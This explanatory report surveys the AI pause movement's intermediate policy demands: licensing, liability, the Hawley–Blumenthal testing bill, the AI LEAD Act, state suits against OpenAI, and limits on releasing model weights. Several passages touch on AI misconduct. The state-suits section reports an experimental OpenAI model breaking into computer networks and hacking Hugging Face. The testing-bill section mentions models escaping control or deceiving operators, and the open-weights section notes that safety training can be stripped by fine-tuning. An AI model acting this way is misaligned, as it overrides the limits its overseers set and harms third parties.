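# The intermediate policy measures that AI pause groups support

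## The pause groups, their main demand and the smaller measures they support

Since 2023, a few organisations have campaigned for governments to halt the development of more powerful general AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of work. They fear that developers will build AI that nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. No government has imposed a halt. The same organisations have also backed measures that fall well short of one, including state laws on the most advanced models, European rules for general-purpose AI, and legal responsibility for harm caused by AI.

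The groups' main demand is a halt, though they differ on whether it should come through national law or a treaty, and on whether it should last for a limited time, until some condition is met, or permanently. An intermediate measure is a rule short of a halt that a group supports while it campaigns for one. The distinction can be hard to apply, because most proposals for a halt contain smaller rules, and some smaller rules would work as a halt if they were strict enough.

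### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It is now an international federation of more than fifteen national groups. In its charter of March 2026, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and adds that it does not want AI development to stop permanently.

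PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, with its own leadership and strategy. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, its founder, Holly Elmore, says it wants a treaty that pauses frontier development until there is representative oversight and the work can continue safely. That is close to PauseAI's demand, but the two organisations have fallen out over conduct. The discussion under the 2026 announcement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is largely about PauseAI's objection to attacks on people's character.

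ControlAI, founded in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, lobbies legislators directly and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes the group's most notable achievement as a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and peers. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under it, states would agree not to build AI above a set limit on computing power, the "Moratorium Threshold", and to regulate AI above a lower limit, the "Danger Threshold".

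Stop AI wants a permanent ban. It grew out of the hashtag "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks). Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started the group in 2024. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer, they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI protesters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

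The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, has gone furthest in drafting legal language for a halt. *Article I* of its draft treaty would bar states from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. States would also have to forbid activities that "materially advance" toward it, since nobody knows which further step would produce it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by the MIRI researcher Scher (2025), compares continuing AI development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog.

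The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Within weeks, it also published a policy brief of smaller measures, including liability. By October 2025, FLI was asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

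The groups mean different things by "halt". PauseAI and PauseAI US want developers to stop training the next generation of models now. FLI's 2025 demand is for a ban on superintelligence, but it doesn't specify how close developers may come to it. MIRI would also ban the work leading up to it.

### The terms the measures use

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model gives better answers on a large body of text, images or tasks. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them once they are released.

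Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^25 (ten trillion trillion). A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. It is only a rough guide to ability, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers get more ability out of the same computation.

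Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission before training or releasing a model. Under liability rules, the developer can proceed without permission but must pay if the model causes harm. The injured person ordinarily has to prove that the developer was careless, but not under strict liability. A transparency law is lighter than either measure. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether to train or release a model.

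### PauseAI's Proposal, item by item

PauseAI lists the measures it wants in the PauseAI Proposal, which it revises from time to time. The proposal is the fullest list that any of the protest groups has published, and it contains three kinds of measures. Halts forbid training beyond a set limit. Permission gates let developers proceed case by case with an authority's approval. The remaining measures make development more expensive or slower without stopping any model outright.

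The first kind of halt is a national one. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, above all the United States, or California alone, since virtually all the leading companies are there. It also conceded that no country would hold back for long while others pressed on, so it asked for a treaty. By 2026, however, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described PauseAI's demand as a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". Yet in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew a surge of public attention, Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, again wrote that every government can act within its own borders. PauseAI seems to want national action as a route to a treaty, without appearing to ask one country to stop alone.

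The second halt, the core of the treaty, would ban training powerful general AI unless its safety can be guaranteed. In 2024 PauseAI based the threshold on GPT-4. The ban covered any model that had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 operations in training, or had capabilities that its makers expected to exceed GPT-4's. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the third criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold hardly changed, and by late 2026 it is far below the level of the most advanced models. Both versions exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

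The 2025 version also adds a passage on how to get a treaty. PauseAI complained that three international AI summits had produced nothing legally binding, and that ordinary treaty-making takes years and is prone to vetoes. It asked for a faster process that includes both the United States and China and that no single country can block, but it did not explain how such a process would work.

A new international agency would run the permission gates, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. That threshold is a thousandth of the size at which the halt begins, and it would cover models small enough to run on a laptop. The agency would also have to approve deployments, after testers had tried to get the model to behave dangerously.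 For enforcement, PauseAI suggests tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers.

By April 2026 PauseAI (2026) had added another kind of condition for deployment. A large enough coalition of countries could veto a superhuman system even if it were safe, and could object to the instructions its makers give it or the values they instil. The condition is also meant to stop one company or country from deciding alone what such a system is for.

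PauseAI briefly lists two proposals under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down". The first is a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, which it says would help with copyright disputes, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress toward superintelligence. The second is to hold a model's developers liable for criminal acts that people commit with it, to give them more reason to make it safe. PauseAI words the liability proposal broadly and does not say whether victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent.

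The last measures on PauseAI's list are meant for a time when a potentially superintelligent model can be trained for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers. PauseAI expects this because training costs keep falling. Inspecting data centres would then be of little use, so it suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and limiting hardware improvements through controls on chip design and on the machines that make chips. Its example of an important publication is the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind virtually all recent language models. In 2024 and 2025 it compared enforcement to the measures used against illegal pornography. In the 2026 version it cites biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. PauseAI's measures would slow development, but their main purpose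 is to keep a halt enforceable. They are more intrusive than anything else on the list because they would also bind university researchers and chipmakers who train no frontier models.

### Where a halt shades into a smaller measure

PauseAI's core rule would allow training only if its safety can be guaranteed. No developer can give that guarantee today, so the rule amounts to a halt. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may prove unsolvable, and writes that in that case such training should never be allowed. The demand, which its charter presents as temporary, could therefore become permanent under its current wording.

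A pause that lasts until a condition is met is a much weaker rule when that condition is within reach. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, combines a stronger rule with a weaker one. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but would pause other advanced development only until a federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, other advanced development could proceed, subject to review.

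Even the strictest drafts would let some training proceed under conditions. MIRI would ban the largest training runs but allow middle-sized ones under monitoring. Under MIRI's *Article IV*, an international body could request copies of a model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development would stop if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Both this treaty and PauseAI's plan include a pause, but they differ on who bears the burden of proof, which would matter a great deal in practice. PauseAI would forbid training until someone shows it is safe, while the treaty would allow it until someone finds it is not.

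Measures that raise costs can also come close to halting AI development. A ban on copyrighted training data would have that effect if developers could not buy licences for the data they need, but otherwise it would just add an expense. Liability so heavy that no insurer will cover it could also bring development near a halt.

A workable way to distinguish a pause from a smaller measure is to ask whether the rule would forbid the next more powerful model on the day it takes effect. PauseAI's proposed treaty would do so. A transparency law, or a licensing system with standards that a careful developer could meet, might slow development but would not forbid that model.

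### Listing a measure, campaigning for it, and not opposing it

A measure's inclusion in the Proposal doesn't show that PauseAI has campaigned for it. The two lines on copyright, for example, don't indicate whether anyone at PauseAI has ever written to a legislator about it. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI typically leaves writing policy to organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI, and builds public support around one demand, because they think a movement needs one. Fournes' requests to governments in September 2026 are consistent with this. He asked the American president to negotiate a pause treaty with China, and asked Britain to convene a summit for such a treaty, but named no smaller bill.

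PauseAI US says in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* that it advocates both a global treaty and federal and state safeguards. There is evidence that it campaigns for the safeguards. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US reports 500 calls by constituents against preemption, the displacement of state AI laws by a federal one. It describes that effort as successful, but the number of calls doesn't show how much they affected the outcome.

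PauseAI US has also lobbied for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems at the Department of Energy, according to the Axios report *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of the group's conference in Washington, describes the talking points that volunteers took to Congress. They were to lead with a treaty and public statements on extinction risk. The bill came third, as the "compromise" option, and had the group's official endorsement. Volunteers who met members of the Senate Commerce Committee were also to ask for a floor vote on it. The participant had mixed feelings about the bill, having heard some people call it a messaging bill and others a solid piece of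 transparency regulation.

The weakest position is not opposing a measure. Fournes writes that the public following that PauseAI is building would be "net-positive" for many good policies, such as red lines, an international agency and ways of verifying compliance. He expresses goodwill toward a class of policies without endorsing any bill. Silence about a bill is even weaker evidence of support, since a small organisation may not have had time to read it.

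### The stepping-stone view and the substitution view

Two common arguments for backing smaller measures do not depend on whether those measures bring a halt closer. The first is that they are worth having anyway. PauseAI US writes, "If we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world." The second is that demanding a halt makes moderate measures easier to pass. PauseAI US expects to have most of its effect this way, by widening the range of policies that politicians regard as respectable.

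The stepping-stone view holds that winning a partial measure makes a halt more likely. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the phrase "stepping stone" for laws that are less directly useful but easier to pass today, and that prepare the way for more ambitious ones. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its governance team, explains how this might happen. It grants that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence, but argues that officials would learn to assess advanced models and Congress would receive regular reports on what those models can do. The bill would also set a precedent for imposing costs on developers and give the United States more credibility in negotiations with other countries.

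The substitution view is the claim that winning a partial measure makes a halt less likely by relieving the pressure for one. Legislators who have passed a law on AI safety can tell voters they have dealt with the issue, and may not want to return to it for years. Supporters may become less active or stop campaigning. Companies that comply can cite the law as proof that their work is under control, and a regulator that supervises frontier development comes to depend on that development continuing.

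## Licensing and liability, from the first proposals of 2023

FLI attached smaller measures to its demand for a pause almost from the start. Three weeks after its open letter of 22 March 2023 had asked laboratories for a six-month pause, it gave governments seven recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), to follow whether or not the laboratories paused. The laboratories carried on. FLI asked governments to:

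1. Require independent audits of general-purpose models, models that take a lot of computation to train, and models likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. A developer could not release such a model until an accredited auditor had certified it.
2. Make access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres, chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were.
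3. Set up national AI agencies with the power to decide which systems they oversee, order assessments of those systems' effects and act on the risks they find.
4. Make developers of general-purpose models, and of models for critical uses, strictly liable for harm. If a developer had authorised another company to deploy its model, a victim could recover the full damages from either.
5. Require developers to put an identifying mark inside each model, so that they can take action against whoever leaks it. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked the month before.
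6. Spend much more public money on technical safety research, including at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory.
7. Fund standards for showing whether content is AI-generated, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and require AI systems to put their users' interests first.

FLI conceded that governments might not manage all this in six months, but argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. The brief thus presents the pause as a way to give governments time to write the smaller measures, whereas MIRI later presented smaller measures as stepping stones to a halt.

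### How a licence works

FLI's first two recommendations amount to licensing, as do the approvals in PauseAI's proposal. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime in September 2023 in a short outline, archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The three proposals differ at almost every step.

A licensing law must specify a trigger, the feature of a model or company that makes a license necessary. Blumenthal and Hawley chose "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as their example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. PauseAI's example threshold of one billion parameters would cover far more developers. The trigger also determines when a developer has to apply. FLI would require a certificate after training and before release, while its condition on computing power would apply before training begins. The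 earlier check matters more to people who fear losing control of a model while it is still in the laboratory.

The proposals set different conditions for approval. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a developer would register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. Most of these requirements concern procedure, and a developer could follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model. FLI's auditors would certify a model once the developer had taken "appropriate measures" to reduce its risks, disclosed the remaining risks and planned how to limit any harm. PauseAI is stricter and would allow deployment only if testers found no dangerous capabilities.

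A licensing system needs someone with the power to refuse approval. FLI proposed that accredited private auditors decide whether to grant certificates. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed giving the decision to an independent public body, and PauseAI to an international agency. Private auditors may be quicker to set up, but if developers choose and pay them, a strict auditor will lose customers.

A licence usually carries continuing conditions. The framework's public body could audit companies, and developers would have to keep their safety programmes running. This implies that a developer could lose its licence for letting them lapse, but neither the framework nor PauseAI's 2024 proposal includes a procedure for withdrawing one. In practice, a regulator would need grounds for withdrawal, such as a failed audit or a serious incident, and the power to order the developer to switch the model off.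 The order would work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights people had already downloaded.

The standard of proof determines how closely licensing resembles a halt on training more powerful models. If the law lets a regulator refuse any developer who cannot prove that such a model will be safe, and none can, the regulator could refuse them all, which would have the same effect as a ban. If the regulator asks only for appropriate measures, every applicant may get a licence. FLI used both standards in the same brief. It wanted laboratories to stay paused until they could ensure that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but asked much less of a developer seeking a certificate.

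A slow regulator can impose a shorter halt without refusing any licenses. If each review takes nine months, every new model arrives nine months late. A pause group and an AI company could therefore support the same licensing law while expecting very different results. A new government could also change the result by appointing a new regulator.

Critics object that licensing favours large firms because much of the cost of applying is the same for every applicant. A $10 million application would add 1% to a billion-dollar training budget but use up the entire budget of a start-up with $10 million. Large firms can also hire the regulator's former staff and lobby for rules that suit them. A high threshold largely answers the objection about cost. FLI expected the most powerful models to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers, so a rule confined to those models would hardly affect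 small ones. This argument doesn't apply to PauseAI's one-billion-parameter example. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which would help with the hiring of former staff but wouldn't stop companies from lobbying.

### Licensing in Congress, 2023 to 2026

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was an outline with no legal force. According to Inside Global Tech, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The framework's licensing plan resembles what FLI had asked for five months earlier, but that doesn't mean FLI or any other pause group endorsed it.

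The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the two senators introduced on 29 September, is much weaker on this point. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and training details. Officials would test how likely each model was to escape control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure.

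Developers would have to meet these duties before deploying a covered model, but if they did, the department could not refuse the model even if it had done badly on every test. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep training models and using them internally. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of violations at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, which the largest developers could afford.

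The bill does prepare for licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, certification and automatic monitoring of AI hardware. Officials would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". They would update the plan every year while the programme ran, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would also control the threshold for which models are covered, since changing the definition would require a joint resolution.

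Whether the plan would lead to actual licensing is a matter of political judgement. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because of the duty to hand over information and the fines, and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. MIRI welcomes the bill for a similar reason. But the *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding, and a testing office without money might produce little that Congress could use.

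The bill that PauseAI US endorsed would make testing compulsory and leave licensing for Congress to consider later. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 revives the idea of federal approval.

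### Negligence, strict liability and a firm that cannot pay

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Under strict liability in American product law, the person does not have to prove carelessness but must still show that a defect in the product caused the harm.

Pause groups have asked for broader liability than that. FLI wanted developers "strictly liable for resulting harms to individuals, property, communities, and society", and did not mention defects. Taken literally, PauseAI's call to hold developers "liable for criminal acts committed using their AI systems" would make a developer pay for a fraud a stranger committed with its model, even if the model worked as intended.

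An example shows how liability is meant to change a firm's behaviour. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A safety test costs $4 million and would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm, meaning the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, is $10 million without the test and $2 million with it. The test prevents $8 million of expected harm for $4 million, so it is worth running.

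Under strict liability, a firm that can pay the full $1 billion will run it. A firm with only $300 million faces a different calculation because it cannot lose more than it has.

| The firm's expected cost under strict liability | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay all damages | $4m + $2m = $6m | $10m |
| It can pay at most $300m | $4m + $0.6m = $4.6m | $3m |

The poorer firm saves money by skipping the test, although the danger to everyone else is the same. With these numbers, the test saves money only for a firm with more than $500 million at stake.

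Negligence gives the richer firm the same reason to test. A court could find that a careful firm would have spent $4 million to prevent $8 million of expected harm, and make a firm that skipped the test pay. But under negligence, a firm that runs the test owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, and the victims bear the loss. This can affect whether a firm releases the model. If the model would earn $5 million before these costs, a firm facing negligence would test it, release it and expect to keep $1 million. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to lose $1 million and would not release it. Strict liability therefore restrains development more, which may be why FLI asked for it.

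The firm's decision in the example also depends on its own estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of harm without the test at 0.1% and expects the test to remove four-fifths of that, the test appears to save only $0.8 million, and even a rich firm would skip it. Liability relies on developers to judge their own risks well, a task that licensing assigns to a regulator.

A developer with enough assets to lose has a reason to test its systems before anyone is hurt, so the usual complaint that liability acts only after the harm is partly wrong. The complaint is much stronger for very large harms. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would put the insurer's assets at risk too and give it a reason to insist on testing, but no insurer could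 cover the worst cases either. Liability therefore gives far too weak an incentive to prevent the danger that pause groups fear most, and its practical use to them is in making developers pay for smaller harms.

### The AI LEAD Act

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had already proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm and clarifying that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. In 2024, California's SB 1047 also included liability terms. On 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced both the testing bill with Blumenthal and a federal liability bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), with Senator Dick Durbin. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, he compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it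 injures their child.

The bill includes both negligence and strict liability. A claimant could win by proving that the developer took too little care over the design or the warnings, or that the product did not match an express promise. In a claim over careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The claimant could also win by showing that the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used, or misused in a foreseeable way. The developer would then be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

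Two of the bill's definitions suit general AI models well. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer would find it harder to argue that a harmful ability was not part of the design. It also counts financial loss and severe distress as harm, along with physical injury. The bill is still narrower than PauseAI's demand, because a crime committed with a model would not by itself make the developer liable. The victim would also have to prove a defect, a lack of care or a broken promise.

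Under the sponsors' proposal, a claimant could also recover from the deployer, the company or person using the model, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the example above, a deployer with $2 billion could be liable for the full $1 billion in damages, so it would have good reason to demand the $4 million test before using the model. The deployer could seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little if the developer were insolvent. The approach fails where both companies are small or the harm exceeds their combined assets.

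The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue for money and for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could prevent a harm from being repeated. States could keep stronger protections. The most disputed provision would allow new suits over harm that occurred before the bill became law. National Law Review warns that this could raise due process and fairness concerns. The provision also would not deter harm, because developers cannot change what they have already released.

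Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker that lists no roll-call votes on it. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. PauseAI's general demand for liability is not an endorsement of this bill.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing state law, without waiting for Congress to act. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports four claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

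The product liability claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are the closest test of what FLI asked for in 2023. The state argues that ChatGPT is a product, that it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that its dangers outweigh its benefits. It lists "the extinction of humanity" among those dangers and says OpenAI's own leaders have acknowledged it. Most of the case concerns more immediate harm, including suicide, violence and behavioural addiction among teenagers. The court will have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product, a question that the AI LEAD Act would settle for federal claims. The state must also show that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT more safely. Some of its suggestions, such as more safety testing and keeping safety teams in place, concern OpenAI's conduct and seem to fit a negligence claim better than a product defect claim.

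The states moved closer to regulating development itself after an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) describes. They also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it showed that it could run them in "a controlled and responsible way", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Like a licensing requirement, their letter put the burden of proof on the developer, but it didn't have the same legal force.

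Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that on 28 September Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. The motion cites the Hugging Face hack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, report that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, challenged Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down".

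If the court granted the order in those terms, OpenAI could not develop its next model until the guardrails were in place. The liability suit would then have produced a conditional pause for OpenAI, while its competitors could carry on. The length of the pause would depend on what the judge accepted as a guardrail. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as still under deliberation.

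Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts but coordinated their cases and share the same outside lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

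Suits over deception may do little to slow development, because a company that loses one can pay the penalty, change its advertising, add warnings and go on to train a more powerful model. Iowa's suit could reach further. Bernard and Hendrix note that it has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which concerns what the company does during development, before it sells anything. No pause group is a party to any of the nine state suits.

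## Limits on releasing model weights, from the 2023 protest at Meta

On 29 September 2023, Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, led a protest she had organised outside Meta's office in San Francisco against the company's practice of publishing its model weights. Once strangers have copied the weights, neither a regulator's order nor an award of damages can retrieve them. Elmore's *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023) asked Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for harms its AIs caused. The organisers' press release, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), describes the protesters only as "concerned citizens", so the protest is good evidence of what Elmore wanted but weaker evidence of any organisation's policy.

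Elmore chose Meta because, unlike the other leading laboratories, it planned to keep publishing weights. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within weeks someone leaked the weights online. Meta then published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download, according to *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, beSpacific's extract from an IEEE Spectrum report.

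The press release warned that people could already use language models to scale up phishing, suggest cyberattacks and help plan biological attacks, and that the models would get better at all of this. Elmore wanted AI regulated like medicines or aeroplanes, "so that it is safe before it is released". According to DailyAI, one banner read "Don't open source doomsday", and Elmore's main argument was that publishing weights becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

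Some people who sympathised with the protest objected to its announcement, which called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". They said Llama 2 was not nearly dangerous enough to justify the phrase, and feared that false alarms about weak models would discredit later warnings about strong ones. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that future releases would be worse. The critics were right about Llama 2, which caused no catastrophe, but Elmore's argument about the policy has held up better because it did not depend on Llama 2.

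Meta did not change course. The organisers said that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, and that the company trusted "good guy AIs" to beat "bad guy AIs". The organisers were opponents of Meta's policy, but the company's own statements were just as firm. After the leak in March, it had said it would continue its open research (Guzman, 2023). In December 2024, Meta vice president Manohar Paluri told a conference it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world "where we enclose AI" (Fortune, 2024).

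### Why a release cannot be recalled

A model's weights are a file that is easy to copy. Once a few thousand people in many countries have copies on their own machines, the developer cannot remove those copies by deleting the original. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests through an interface, so it can filter questions and answers, watch for misuse, close an abuser's account, fix a fault overnight or withdraw the model. It loses all these controls when it publishes the weights.

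Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a late and fairly cheap stage of training. Anyone with the weights can also undo much of that work by training the model further, at a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. Llama 2 users didn't even need to do this, because Meta also released a base version that had never had safety training.

Publishing weights also lets others skip training, the most expensive part of building a model. Training a model like LLaMA typically took hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald, while people who have the weights can use the model quickly and cheaply. Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a model for military use, GZERO Media reported. Meta had rules on how people could use its models,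 but licence rules are hard to enforce against a foreign army.

A model's abilities can also grow after its release. PauseAI notes in its 2024 proposal that new methods for running models could "drastically change what can be done with existing models". A developer might test a model honestly, find nothing dangerous and publish its weights, and a year later someone might find a way to make it much more capable. The developer of a closed model could then add a safeguard.

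Even if a release can't be undone, its harm need not be permanent. Old models fall behind, and defenders can use the time to repair software or screen orders for dangerous materials. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them. The irreversibility argument therefore shows that a mistake is more serious with an open release than with a closed one, and that regulators should want stronger evidence of safety before an open release, but not that every release is dangerous.

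### Five ways to limit release

A government could ban the publication of weights for models above a threshold. The rule is simple, but the threshold is hard to set. Training computation is a poor measure because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, a process called distillation. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta used distillation for Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that run on a laptop. A threshold based on ability would cover such models, but a government could apply it only after a model had been built and tested. Elmore's 2023 demand that Meta stop publishing weights altogether was stricter than a threshold, but she addressed it to one company and did not draft a law.

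A second approach would require developers to pass tests before release. PauseAI's 2024 proposal has no separate item on open weights, but its rule on approval before deployment would cover them if publishing weights counts as deployment. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 plan for certification before release would work similarly. Testers would have to examine an open model without its safeguards, because some users will remove them, and leave a margin for later improvements. An open model could therefore fail even if it would have passed as a closed product.

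Developers can also release a model in stages. They might offer it through an interface for some months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if nothing serious happens. Or they might give the weights to approved researchers first. Meta released the first LLaMA this way, but the weights leaked within weeks. The San Francisco protesters asked for "responsible release", which could include staging, but they did not specify any stages.

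Making developers responsible for what others do with a model would discourage release without forbidding it. Elmore's third request and PauseAI's call for liability both suggest this approach. The developer of an open model would owe damages for the acts of people it cannot identify, monitor or cut off, using versions of the model it has never seen. Strict enforcement would work much like a ban, because few companies would dare publish a very capable model. But if courts excused developers whenever a user had altered the model, developers would escape liability for almost all serious misuse.

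All four limits fail if someone steals the weights, so a fifth measure is security. Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers, spies and their own staff. The identifying mark that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023 would help trace a leak but not recover the copies. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) explains that exporting such models anywhere, even to allies, would raise the chance of their reaching countries such as China. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a company would have needed a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer but could have published the same weights to the whole world. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group but not a pause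 group, wanted the controls to cover open models too, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

### The case for open release

Opponents of limits argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took this approach in a July 2024 report on open weights that President Biden had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict releases for the time being, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

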